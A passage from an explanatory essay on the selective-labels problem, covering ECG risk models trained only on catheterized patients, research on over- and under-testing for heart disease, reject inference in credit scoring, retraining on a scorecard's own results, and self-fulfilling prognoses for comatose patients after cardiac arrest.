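Whether this reverses the model's ranking depends on how much visible disease there is to outweigh it. In the simulation, visible disease affects 5% of the remaining patients at the healthiest trace and 35% at the worst. Adding the two kinds of disease together gives the overall risk that a perfect model would learn from tested patients, and the risk that untested patients actually have:

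| Share of all patients with invisible disease | Group | Risk at healthiest trace | Risk at middling trace | Risk at worst trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Tested | 28% | 26% | 38% |
| 5% | Untested | 6% | 21% | 38% |
| 32% | Tested | 75% | 55% | 56% |
| 32% | Untested | 14% | 30% | 56% |

With 5%, the model is already wrong about the healthiest traces, which it ranks above middling ones. But it still puts the worst traces at the top, and its AUROC among untested patients stays above 0.5. With 32%, it gives the healthiest traces the highest risk of all, and the AUROC falls to 0.38. The crossover comes when invisible disease makes up roughly 35% to 40% of all cases. (The 5% of patients in the first example are about 21% of cases.)

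The reversal requires both invisible disease and selective testing. If doctors chose patients for angiography at random, invisible disease would make the model less accurate but would not reverse which traces it rates as dangerous. More data from tested patients would not prevent the reversal, because the simulated model already estimates their risk perfectly.

A standard remedy is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. With weights calculated from the trace alone, the AUROC stayed at 0.378. It rose to 0.638 when the weights also took account of the alarming sign. Corrections for verification bias in cancer screening have the same weakness when the records are incomplete. Training the model only on visible disease also gave 0.638, without any record of the sign. That model's risk estimates are too low for patients with invisible disease, but it ranks patients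 in a useful order.

### How well the data fit the explanation

Invisible disease was probably common enough in Chongqing to matter. Unstable angina accounted for 70% of the acute coronary syndromes in the training data, and the crossover in the simulation comes when invisible cases make up a little under half of the cases that testing finds. The comparison is rough because unstable angina sometimes changes the trace and real doctors don't follow the simulated policy.

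The NSTEMI result fits less well, because these heart attacks can also occur with a normal trace, yet the model trained on them did nearly as well as the one trained on STEMI. Enough of them may leave some mark on the trace. On held-out patients from Chongqing, the NSTEMI model detected NSTEMI with an AUROC of 0.737. The STEMI and unstable angina models scored 0.908 and 0.618 on the conditions they were trained to detect.

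A more serious difficulty is that the headline comparison changes both the patients and the outcome. The three models had AUROCs of 0.740 or more when predicting stents and surgery among catheterized patients, and below 0.5 when predicting cardiac events among untested ones. Some of that drop could come from the change of outcome. For example, doctors diagnose unstable angina only if troponin stays normal, while many of the cardiac events involved raised troponin, so a model that recognizes unstable angina should tend to give low scores to people with such events. The unstable angina model did so even among catheterized patients, where its AUROC for cardiac events was 0.402.

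Comparing the two columns of the first results table avoids this problem, because the outcome is the same in both. The unstable angina model still did worse among untested patients, and the occlusion model did better. Both differences are in the direction the researchers' explanation predicts, but they are much smaller than in the headline figures. The comparison is still imperfect, because many catheterized patients received treatment that could have prevented an event.

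The events are only a proxy for missed disease. A patient with an overlooked blockage may go 30 days without an event, and another may die of something unrelated to the coronary arteries. Doctors may also have known that a patient had heart trouble but decided that the patient was too frail for catheterization, in which case they didn't miss the disease. About 12.7% of the untested visits were followed by an event, which seems too many for overlooked blockages alone to explain. The researchers got similar results when they counted only deaths and when they used events confirmed by troponin. The reversal is therefore less likely to depend on one definition of an event, although deaths have many causes too.

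The researchers recommend training ECG models on conditions that the trace can show, and testing them on patients outside the group doctors chose for angiography. Developers can follow the first part without the second. The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025) describes an evaluation of Queen of Hearts, a model trained to detect acute occlusion. Doctors had already called in the catheterization team for all 1,032 patients, so the results are good evidence about false alarms in that group, but not about heart attacks that doctors failed to suspect.

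### Too many tests and too few

Obermeyer had worked on the same gap before, with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; published in a journal in 2022), they examined whether doctors test the right people, using 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. They left out patients aged 80 or over and those already seriously ill. Doctors ordered catheterization or a stress test in 2.9% of the visits.

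The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to a stent or bypass surgery, using 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, such as past diagnoses and the main symptom. They counted a test as positive if it led to one of these treatments. This standard is fallible because cardiologists sometimes treat patients who don't need treatment. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, calls even a blockage seen during catheterization a "good (but not perfect) proxy".

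Over-testing was the easier error to establish, because tested patients have results. Among patients not used to train the model, about 1% of tests in the lowest-risk tenth led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest-risk tenth. On average, testing cost $89,714 for each year of life it saved, which is below the $150,000 limit health economists often use. But 62% of the tests exceeded that limit, and in the lowest-risk fifth the cost per year of life saved was $1.35 million. If cardiologists treat too readily, these tests are worth even less.

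Under-testing was harder to show. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the model's highest-risk group, but they might have had good reasons not to test the others. If the model's predictions were right, 2,738 of the untested high-risk patients would have tested positive. Doctors had found only 266 positives in the same sample, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought it implausible that there were ten times as many among the untested.

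The model lacked some information that the doctors had seen, including ECGs, which the researchers left out because many patients had none. When they added ECGs for the patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. A hospital that treated every disagreement with the model as a doctor's mistake would therefore have been wrong about many patients.

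Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Overall, 1.1% had a major cardiac event. In the highest-risk group, which contained 0.15% of the untested, 15.6% did. Clinical rules generally treat a 2% risk as high enough to consider testing. Some events will be missing from these figures because, apart from deaths, the researchers could see only those that brought a patient back to the same health system.

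Doctors may have recognized the danger and judged the patients unfit for treatment. To check this, the researchers looked for patients whom doctors had apparently never suspected of having a heart problem. Even a frail patient normally gets an ECG if anyone suspects one, since the test costs little and carries no risk. Among high-risk untested patients, 4.3% of those without an ECG and 6.6% of those without a troponin test had an event within 30 days.

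These patients were at real risk, and the model ranked them in the right order, unlike the ECG models in the later study. One likely reason is that the researchers did not train it only on tested patients. Its inputs included a prediction of cardiac events that they had trained on untested patients. This was a sensible way to work around the missing test results, but it means that the high event rate among high-scoring patients partly reflects what the model was built to find. That rate shows that those patients were in danger, but it doesn't show that a test would have helped them.

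### Nursing shifts as a natural experiment

To study whether testing helps, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived during different shifts. Patients first see a triage team, mostly nurses, whose impressions can influence the doctor's decisions. For example, a nurse may miss that someone with chest pain is sweating. As a result, doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others. If similar patients arrive on each shift, these differences in testing create a natural experiment, as differences in leniency between judges do in bail cases.

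The researchers compared shifts at the same time of day and week. For each patient, they calculated the shift's testing rate from the other patients on that shift. Age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease did not differ significantly between high-testing and low-testing shifts, and predicted risk differed only slightly.

On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better over the following year, as one would expect if most of the extra tests went to people without a blockage. But among the highest-risk patients, about 1% to 2% of the total, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were roughly a third less likely to die within a year, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points.

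This is the study's best evidence that doctors were missing people whom a test would have helped, because it doesn't require knowing who had a blockage. It does assume that shifts that tested more patients did not also provide better care in other ways. The lack of any benefit for low-risk patients is evidence that they didn't, but a team that is better at spotting very sick people might help only the high-risk group.

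The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. The researchers estimate that doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients in the quarter of shifts with the most testing, and 5.8% in the quarter with the least. If the difference in deaths came from a similar gap in testing, there was about one fewer death for every 11 extra tests. But the study's cost calculations assume that a stent removes only a quarter of the harm from a blockage, so the true benefit is probably smaller, though it could still be large enough to justify the tests.

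The comparison also provides no evidence about patients whom every shift would leave untested, so the extent of under-testing is very uncertain. The researchers' estimates range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number of tests doctors currently order. The lower estimate counts only the extra tests the highest-risk group would get if every shift tested them at the rate of the high-testing shifts. The higher one assumes that untested patients would benefit as much as tested patients with the same score, which the ECG data had already given reason to doubt. Under the lower estimate, better targeting would reduce the total number of tests by 47%, and 29% of the remaining tests would go to people whom doctors don't test now.

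A hospital could not get the same improvement by telling doctors to test less. On the shifts with the least testing, doctors cut tests by about 87% for low-risk patients and 82% for high-risk patients. This saved money on wasted tests but also eliminated most of the tests that might have found a blockage.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found a similar pattern of over- and under-testing in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The insurance records had no ECGs, troponin results or shift times, so the researchers could not repeat the check on unsuspected patients or the natural experiment.

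### Trials in emergency departments

A randomized trial could show whether giving doctors a risk score improves care. It would compare later heart attacks and deaths between groups, so not every patient would need an angiogram. A notice from NBER, an American economics research organization, describes plans for one such trial, HEARTSPOT, in which emergency doctors would use an existing AI model to decide whom to test. The grant funding the trial runs to August 2029 and gives particular attention to patients with dementia, according to its public record, NIH's *Project 1* (2024). Mullainathan and Obermeyer acknowledge funding from the same grant, although neither the notice nor the grant record identifies the model as theirs.

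Trials of other tools have been less encouraging than the simulations. In the RAPIDxAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 12 emergency departments in South Australia to use an AI tool or give standard care to about 3,000 patients with raised troponin (American College of Cardiology, 2024). Doctors with the tool followed recommended treatment more often, but their patients' cardiovascular outcomes were no better after six months. Medicom reports slightly fewer angiograms among patients without a *type 1* heart attack, the kind that usually begins with a clot in a coronary artery.

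In the same report, the rate of heart attack or cardiovascular death was 19% lower once the researchers left out 165 patients with STEMI. That analysis was exploratory, and its confidence interval (1% to 34% lower) only just excluded no effect, so the result is more a reason for another trial than evidence of a benefit. *Artificial intelligence-augmented decision-making failed to show non-inferiority compared to clinician judgment alone* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarizes a separate study of choosing patients for angiography. In that study, researchers could not rule out that doctors with AI help did worse than doctors without it by more than the margin set for the comparison.

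## Lending: repayment by people who were refused

A lender can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, whereas a hospital can follow the patients it doesn't test and see who has a heart attack. Lenders have worked on the problem of this missing repayment data for decades, partly because misjudging an applicant costs them money.

### How a lender builds a credit score

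A lender starts with loans it has already made and sorts them into good and bad by a rule it chooses, such as counting a loan as bad after three missed monthly payments. A statistical model, often a logistic regression, then estimates how facts such as income, years in a job and existing debts relate to the chance of a bad loan. The lender applies the model to new applicants and accepts those whose estimated risk is below a cutoff.

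Refused applicants never enter the first step, and they can be most of the applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) could use 390,644 of the applications that the American online lender LendingClub received in 2012. It reports that LendingClub made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and refused the other 86% of applications. The default rate for the whole pool could therefore be anywhere from 2%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if every one would have defaulted.

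The weighted average behind that range also applies to applicants of one kind, those with characteristics *x* on the application form. If *a*(*x*) is the share of them the lender accepts, *k*(*x*) the default rate of those accepted, and *u*(*x*) the rate at which those refused would have defaulted, the rate for all of them is

*d*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) × *k*(*x*) + [1 − *a*(*x*)] × ***u*(*x*)**.

The lender can calculate everything on the right except *u*(*x*), which it never observes, and sometimes it can't observe *k*(*x*) either. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reports that the lowest credit score among LendingClub's funded loans in 2014 was 662, and that 66% of the refused applications had scores below that. For those applicants *a*(*x*) is zero, so the right side equals *u*(*x*).

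### Four ways to fill the gap

*Reject inference* is the industry's name for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 applicants look alike on paper. The lender accepted 200 of them, of whom 20 defaulted, and refused the other 800. Four common methods give four different default rates for the group:

| Method | What the lender does about the 800 | Default rate for all 1,000 |
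|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Predicts a 10% risk for each, which is below a 50% cutoff, and labels them all good | 2% |
| Reweighting | Counts each accepted borrower five times | 10% |
| Parcelling | Assumes they default twice as often and labels 160 of them bad at random | 18% |
| Other lenders' records | Finds that 300 borrowed elsewhere and 75 of those defaulted, and applies that 25% to all 800 | 22% |

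**Extrapolation** assumes that the pattern among accepted borrowers continues among refused ones. If it does, extrapolation achieves little. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, point out that the refitted model will be almost the same as the old one but look more precise than it is. Extrapolation can also lead to circular reasoning. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small Malaysian businesses, applied a model built on accepted applicants to 264 refused ones. The model rated 97% of them high risk, and the researchers concluded that the refusals reflected genuine credit risk. But the model was built without data on refused applicants, so its agreement with the refusals is weak evidence that they were right.

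**Reweighting**, also called augmentation, counts each accepted borrower more than once to represent similar applicants who were refused. The lender accepted one in five applicants, so each accepted borrower counts as five. The correction for unchecked women in breast screening works the same way. The method assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same chance of acceptance. The statisticians David Hand and William Henley objected in the 1990s that this assumption fails if the old decision used information that the new model lacks, as with the judge who noticed relatives in the courtroom. Reweighting also cannot help where the lender accepted nobody, because there are no borrowers to count.

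**Parcelling** assigns assumed outcomes to refused applicants to allow for their being riskier than they look on paper. The result depends on a multiplier that the lender has to choose. With a multiplier of three instead of two, the group's default rate would be 26%.

**Using other lenders' records** is the only one of the four methods that adds evidence about the refused people themselves. Crook and Banasik describe an earlier study of business leases in which such records made the estimated share of bad cases considerably more accurate. The method assumes that people repay different lenders equally well, and that those who found a loan elsewhere resemble those who didn't. The second assumption is doubtful because the other lender also chose whom to accept. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) adds that buying the data is unrealistic for some lenders.

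### Why accepted borrowers cannot settle it

A lender would normally choose between methods by testing them on loans it had set aside. Here, those loans all went to accepted borrowers, who would default at about 10% whichever of the four answers was right. *Can reject inference ever work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) addresses this problem. The success of reject inference depends on an assumption that the lender cannot test with data on accepted borrowers.

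Statisticians have tried to solve this problem with a *shadow variable*, a characteristic that predicts default but does not affect acceptance once default and the other characteristics are taken into account. It would help distinguish a lender that is good at identifying applicants who would default from one that is merely strict.

Bücker re-examined an attempt at a German bank to use a variable that was related to default but not to acceptance. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted had defaulted. The original analysis, which Bücker co-authored, used the number of months at the current address because it had almost no connection with acceptance, but it turned out to have almost no connection with default either. The credit bureau score predicted default best, but the bank relied heavily on it when deciding whom to accept.

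Bücker proves that this conflict is unavoidable under certain conditions. If a scorecard makes the best use of its data to predict default, it uses any characteristic that helps, so that characteristic also affects acceptance. An exception is a characteristic whose effect the scorecard cannot represent. For example, a scorecard that allows only straight-line effects cannot represent a risk that is high for both very small and very large values. Based on the German bank's data, an applicant who would repay could have had anywhere from 1.6 to about 600,000 times the odds of acceptance of a similar applicant who would not. This range is approximate because Bücker did not establish how often the method's intervals contain the true value.

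Crook and Banasik could run a better test, because in 1997 a British lender had given credit to nearly everyone who applied, including the roughly one third its normal rules would have refused. A model built only on the people it would have accepted had an AUROC of 0.782 among all applicants, compared with 0.784 for a model built on everyone. This small difference left little for any method to correct, and reweighting lowered the first model's AUROC slightly, to 0.777.

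Testing only on acceptable applicants caused a bigger problem because it made the model look more accurate than it was. The first model classified 76% of acceptable applicants correctly, but only 71% of all applicants.

### A lender that skipped the scoring

If a lender gives loans to a random sample of applicants without scoring them, it can observe the outcomes that lenders otherwise estimate through reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used such a sample from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain. Several of the researchers worked at Monedo at the time. The data covered 2013 to 2019 and included 39,579 loans granted after scoring, 18,047 refusals and 1,967 loans granted without scoring. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

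Of the loans granted after scoring, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those granted without it. The weighted sum gives a rough estimate of the default rate among people Monedo normally refused. If Monedo accepted 40% of applicants, the top of its usual range, about 84% of the people it refused would have had to default to bring the overall rate to 66%. If it accepted 20%, the bottom of the range, the figure is 73%. The study's own files contain more than two accepted applications for every refusal, which would require an impossible default rate of 125%. The files therefore don't match the mix of people in the random sample, perhaps because many refusals are missing or because the random loans came from a riskier period.

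The researchers built scorecards that handled the refused applicants differently and tested them all on the random loans. The last column of the table below shows the share of bad loans among the applicants each scorecard ranked safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUROC | Bad loans among those ranked safest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
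| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit bureau rating | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Extrapolation with a cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The usual methods made little difference, and several did worse than ignoring the refused applicants. Parcelling was hardly a separate test, because the researchers' tuning produced a multiplier of 1, which adds no extra risk. A French study, *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019), also found that reweighting and parcelling gave almost the same results as doing nothing. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some specialists still attribute any benefit to chance, which is understandable when the effects are this small.

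The researchers' method labels only some of the refused applicants. It leaves out those least like the accepted borrowers and chooses those for whom a simple model's predictions have the highest confidence. Including everyone would make the training data more representative but add many wrong labels. The improvement of 1.8 percentage points is useful, but it comes from one lender with an exceptionally high default rate. The 100 repetitions behind the averages reused the same 1,967 loans, so they are not independent confirmations of the result.

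Kozodoi and colleagues found a larger benefit in predicting how well a scorecard would perform. When they tested scorecards on accepted borrowers alone, the estimated AUROC was typically wrong by 0.12. Including refused applicants in the test reduced the error to 0.01. They assigned each refused applicant a random outcome based on predicted risk, calculated the AUROC for the whole group, and averaged the results over repeated draws. This assumes that the predicted risks are roughly right for refused applicants. In simulations, even quite poor predictions worked better than leaving those applicants out, but the researchers needed the random loans to confirm that the method worked at Monedo.

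### The price of finding out

Suppose a lender makes 200 loans of $1,000 to randomly chosen people it would normally refuse. If 30% default and the lender loses 60% of the money on each default, the losses are

200 × 0.30 × $1,000 × 0.60 = $36,000.

The 95% margin of error for the default rate is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.064,

or about 6 percentage points, so the lender learns that the rate is probably between 24% and 36%. To halve the margin, it would need 800 loans and $144,000 in losses.

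Interest reduces the cost of the experiment. If each of the 140 people who repay also pays $150 in interest, the lender gets back $21,000 and the net cost is $15,000. The lender would break even at a default rate of 20%, so the 30% rate in this example would show that its refusals made financial sense on average. If only 12% had defaulted, the lender would have made $12,000 and learned that it had been turning away a profitable group of customers.

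A smaller experiment may be enough to find out whether there is a serious problem. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found, on three real datasets, that approving 2% to 5% of refused applicants was enough to diagnose it at almost no cost. These approvals improved the quality of the refusals, but ordinary accuracy was highest without them, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to make them.

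Information about repayment is most useful to a lender that has many decisions ahead of it. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out the best policy for a simplified lender whose applicants all look the same. The lender should begin by accepting people even when their estimated repayment rate is a little too low to be profitable, and become stricter as it learns. If it values early profits more than later ones, it may eventually stop lending to the group, and would then never learn whether it had just been unlucky with its first borrowers. If it cares only about average profit over an unlimited future, it should always keep accepting some applicants.

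These calculations leave out the effects on the borrowers, whom the experiment puts into debt. In the example, 60 people default. Their credit scores fall, which can make the next loan harder to get, and they may face debt collectors. The other 140 repay loans they would otherwise have been denied. Nobody can tell in advance who will be in which group, and applicants may not know that the lender expected them to default.

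The lender could protect these borrowers by writing off the debts and not reporting the defaults. But if borrowers knew this beforehand, some would have less reason to repay, and the experiment would no longer measure how people repay an ordinary loan. Smaller loans would limit the harm, though people may find them easier to repay.

### When the terms of the loan cause the default

Even for accepted borrowers, a default doesn't prove that the score was right. As *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes, a lender may accept someone a model rates as high risk but charge them a higher interest rate. A $1,000 loan repaid over 12 months costs about $88 a month at 10% interest and $102 at 40%. A borrower who can spare $95 a month will repay at 10% but default at 40%. If the lender charges 40%, it will record a default by a high-risk borrower, which looks like a correct prediction.

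Repayment is not a fully independent check on a credit score, because the score helps set the terms of the loan, and those terms can cause a default. The notation *Y*(1), for the outcome if the lender accepts, doesn't distinguish between loans on different terms. Each combination of interest rate and loan size has its own possible outcome, and the lender sees only one of them. The lender could estimate the effect of the interest rate by varying it at random among similar borrowers.

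The size of the loan causes a similar problem. A high credit limit lets a borrower build up more debt, and a small business given a low limit may not have enough money to earn its repayments. Loan size also makes records harder to compare. According to *Hidden Tails*, LendingClub's files give the amount requested for refused applications, but the amount for funded loans may reflect a reduction by the credit department. Two applicants with the same recorded amount may therefore have asked for different sums.

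### Retraining on the score's own results

Lenders regularly rebuild their scorecards from recent loans, and by then the previous scorecard has affected the data in two ways. It has changed people's behaviour and finances, for example by prompting them to pay off a credit card before applying. It has also decided whose repayment the lender records. Research on *performative prediction*, in which a model changes the population it makes predictions about, had mostly studied the first effect and assumed that every outcome was visible. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, combined the two in a repeating cycle:

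1. The lender puts a model into use.
2. People's characteristics or their chances of repaying change in response.
3. The lender sees the characteristics of everyone who applies and accepts those whose score is above a cutoff.
4. It sees repayment only for the people it accepted.
5. It trains a new model and starts again.

Earlier work had shown that if people's reactions are mild enough and every outcome is visible, this process settles on a *stable* model, one that best fits the population it produces. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this guarantee can fail when refused applicants' outcomes are missing, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

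Their proof uses two groups. Group A contains 90% of applicants, group B contains 10%, and everyone in both would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which cannot be negative. Raising it makes B look safer and A look riskier by the same amount:

predicted chance of repayment = 1/(1 + e^−θ) for B and 1/(1 + e^θ) for A.

With complete records, the best θ is 0, which gives both groups a 50% predicted chance of repaying, because any increase makes the predictions worse for A, the much larger group. But suppose the lender starts with θ slightly above 0 and accepts only people with a predicted chance of at least 50%. It then lends only to B. Everyone in B repays, so retraining raises θ to the maximum the lender allows. If that maximum is 3, the model gives B a 95% chance of repaying and A a 5% chance. Further retraining cannot correct this, because the lender no longer gets repayment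 records from A.

The model is unrealistically crude because it cannot predict that both groups will repay. A more flexible model could, but repayments from group B would still give the lender no evidence about group A.

The researchers propose keeping refused applicants in the training data and giving each one a range for the chance of repayment instead of a single guess. The lender then trains the model to limit its worst-case error within those ranges. Each range might start at 0% to 100%, but it narrows if the lender can assume a limit on how fast repayment changes with people's characteristics. For example, suppose accepted borrowers with a certain score repay 60% of the time, and the rate can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of score. An applicant two units away must then have a chance of repayment between 30% and 90%.

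Valdrighi and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. After each round, applicants' scores rose or fell depending on their chance of repaying and the model's prediction. The average range for refused applicants soon narrowed to about 10 percentage points and later to 8. The resulting model performed almost as well as one trained on everyone's outcomes, and was closer to the stable model than any alternative they tried. Without the ranges, reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference.

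A stable model is not necessarily good for the lender or its applicants, because a different model might produce a better population. In the main simulation, the researchers also gave the method the correct limit on how fast repayment changes. Performance barely worsened when they set the limit up to 50% too high or too low, but a real lender with a strict cutoff cannot estimate the limit from accepted borrowers alone. In a further test, the researchers estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

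## Coma after cardiac arrest: a prediction that can bring about its own outcome

A lender that charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate can cause the default it predicted. In intensive care, a prediction can affect its own outcome even more strongly. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect that a patient in a coma will never recover, the patient will almost certainly die, whether or not the prognosis was right.

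### From coma to withdrawal

In a cardiac arrest, which a heart attack can cause, the heart stops pumping blood. Most people die at once. Many of those who are resuscitated remain in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, more than 150,000 Americans a year are hospitalized after being resuscitated, and around 70% of them die in hospital.

Doctors use several tests to predict whether a comatose patient will recover. *Neurological prognostication after cardiac arrest*, a 2026 review, lists five kinds:

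- a bedside examination, for example of whether the pupils react to light
- an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity
- a test of whether an electrical pulse to a nerve in the arm produces a response in the brain
- blood tests for substances that damaged nerve cells release
- brain scans

Software can combine these results with facts such as the patient's age to estimate the chance of recovery. If the prognosis is poor, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, such as a ventilator. According to the review, most patients who survive the arrest itself die after such treatment is withdrawn.

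European guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours after the arrest before making a prognosis, because many patients take days to wake up. Under the protocol for a current trial, *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, doctors are likewise not to withdraw treatment before then on neurological grounds alone. Doctors don't always wait that long (see the records of one American hospital below).

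### Why the death confirms nothing

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a fictional patient, Hans, whose tests suggest severe brain damage. His doctor and family agree to end treatment, and he dies. The prognosis was a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, because acting on it produced the outcome it predicted. The prophecy was *transformative* if Hans would have recovered with further treatment, and *operative* if he would have had a poor outcome anyway, in which case it changed only how he reached that outcome. His medical record looks the same in both cases.

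This makes a prognostic test look more accurate than it is. Suppose a test predicts a poor outcome for 200 patients, 20 of whom would recover if treatment continued. The test is wrong about 10% of them. Doctors withdraw treatment from 190 of the 200, including 19 of the 20 who would have recovered. Only one patient recovers, so the hospital's records show an error rate of 0.5%. In general,

recorded error rate = *q* × (1 − *w*),

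where *q* is the share of these patients who would recover with treatment and *w* is the share from whom doctors withdraw it. (This assumes that doctors can't tell which patients the test is wrong about.) If doctors always follow the test, *w* is 1 and the recorded error rate is zero, however bad the test is.

The same records can make a better test look worse. Suppose researchers try a perfect new test on these 200 patients without telling the doctors the results. It correctly identifies the 20 who would recover with treatment, but 19 of them die after withdrawal. According to the records, the new test therefore appears to have made 19 errors and the old test only one.

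Keeping the new test's results from the doctors doesn't solve this problem, because they still act on the old test. It does stop the new test from influencing who dies, but Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported withholding the results. There can be good reasons to share them. For example, an experimental EEG might reveal seizures that doctors could treat.

A model trained on these records will have the same bias. If the training data count every death after withdrawal as a failure to recover, the model's predictions will partly reflect which patients doctors withdrew treatment from. If a hospital then withdraws treatment based on those predictions, more patients of the same kind will die, and their deaths will look like further confirmation when someone retrains the model.

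Doctors do find out when a prognosis was too optimistic, because they see the patient survive with severe brain damage. Mertens and colleagues argue that this could make doctors increasingly pessimistic, since they regularly see this kind of mistake and almost never see the opposite one. That is plausible, but they give no data on whether it has happened. Occasionally, a prognosis does turn out to have been too pessimistic. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review, cites cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal so that the patient could donate organs, and the patient recovered well.

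A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of software that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. If the hospital gives a high-risk patient extra help and the patient stays well, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

### Asking experts what would have happened

Specialist opinion is one substitute for the missing outcomes. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues studied 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American medical centre between 2010 and 2022 (*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, March 2025). Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome, because they were brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive.

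The other 1,431 patients (59.8%) died before it was clear whether they could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers counted these deaths as uncertain too, because doctors might have held back treatments such as dialysis. The study's abstract describes all 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal, but the results show that the total includes these 564.

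Half of the withdrawals of life support for neurological reasons happened within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. Yet a quarter of the patients who had good outcomes took more than 91 hours to wake up. Some patients who could have recovered may therefore have died before they had time to wake up.

Without assumptions about the 1,431, the share of all patients who could have had a good outcome is anywhere from 26% to 86%. Elmer and colleagues considered this range too wide to be useful and recruited 38 experts from several countries to narrow it. Groups of three or four discussed each case by video, with the original brain scans and EEGs. Each expert then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

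| Experts' estimates of the chance of recovery | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All below 1% | 518 | 36.2% |
| Some below 1%, some at or above it | 686 | 47.9% |
| All 1% or more | 227 | 15.9% |

In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert estimated the chance at 1% or more. The researchers chose that threshold because doctors and others involved in such care had earlier identified it as important. The 63.8% figure overstates the panel's optimism because it counts only the most optimistic expert in each case. With three experts per case, the table implies that between 32% and 48% of individual estimates were 1% or more. At least one expert estimated the chance at 10% or more in 14.2% of cases, and all three did in only 18 cases.

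A family may reasonably decide to withdraw life support because they believe the patient would not have wanted weeks of intensive care for a slight chance of surviving, perhaps with severe disability. But the family needs an honest estimate of that chance, and the experts disagreed about it in nearly half the cases.

The panel is also not a fully independent check. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made a poor prognosis seem more obvious. They had also learned to make these judgements without finding out what would have happened to patients if treatment had not been withdrawn. If that experience had made all of them too pessimistic, they could agree with each other and still be wrong.

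To test the panel, the researchers showed experts 34 cases again at least a year later, and the new estimates were usually the same or very close. This is good evidence of consistency but not of accuracy. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts the outcome. The experts typically put these patients' chances above 50%, and no estimate was below the "25% to 50%" category. But the case summaries ran up to the patient's discharge from hospital, so signs of improvement may have made these patients easy to recognize. Nobody could test the more important question of how often patients whom the experts consider hopeless would recover.

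### Ten ways to fill in the missing outcomes

Schoeffer and colleagues used the panel's estimates to examine how much a model's predictions depend on what its developers assume about the missing outcomes. They use the term *label indeterminacy* for cases where some outcomes are unknowable and developers have no principled way to choose between methods of filling them in.

Their data came from 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had unknown outcomes. They trained ten models that differed in how they handled those 1,650 patients. The table shows seven of the models. The last column gives the share of patients with unknown outcomes whose predicted chance of recovery was 1% or less, a level at which doctors often consider withdrawing treatment.

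| What the researchers did about the unknown outcomes | AUROC, patients with known outcomes | Unknown cases with a predicted chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Left those patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Left them out, but gave extra weight to similar patients with known outcomes | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assumed that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 0.924 | 23.4% |
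| Used every expert's estimate | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Used only the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Added only the patients for whom every expert's estimate was 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |

All ten models were about equally accurate on patients with known outcomes, so a developer who tested them in the usual way would have no reason to prefer one. But for 323 (19.6%) of the patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%.

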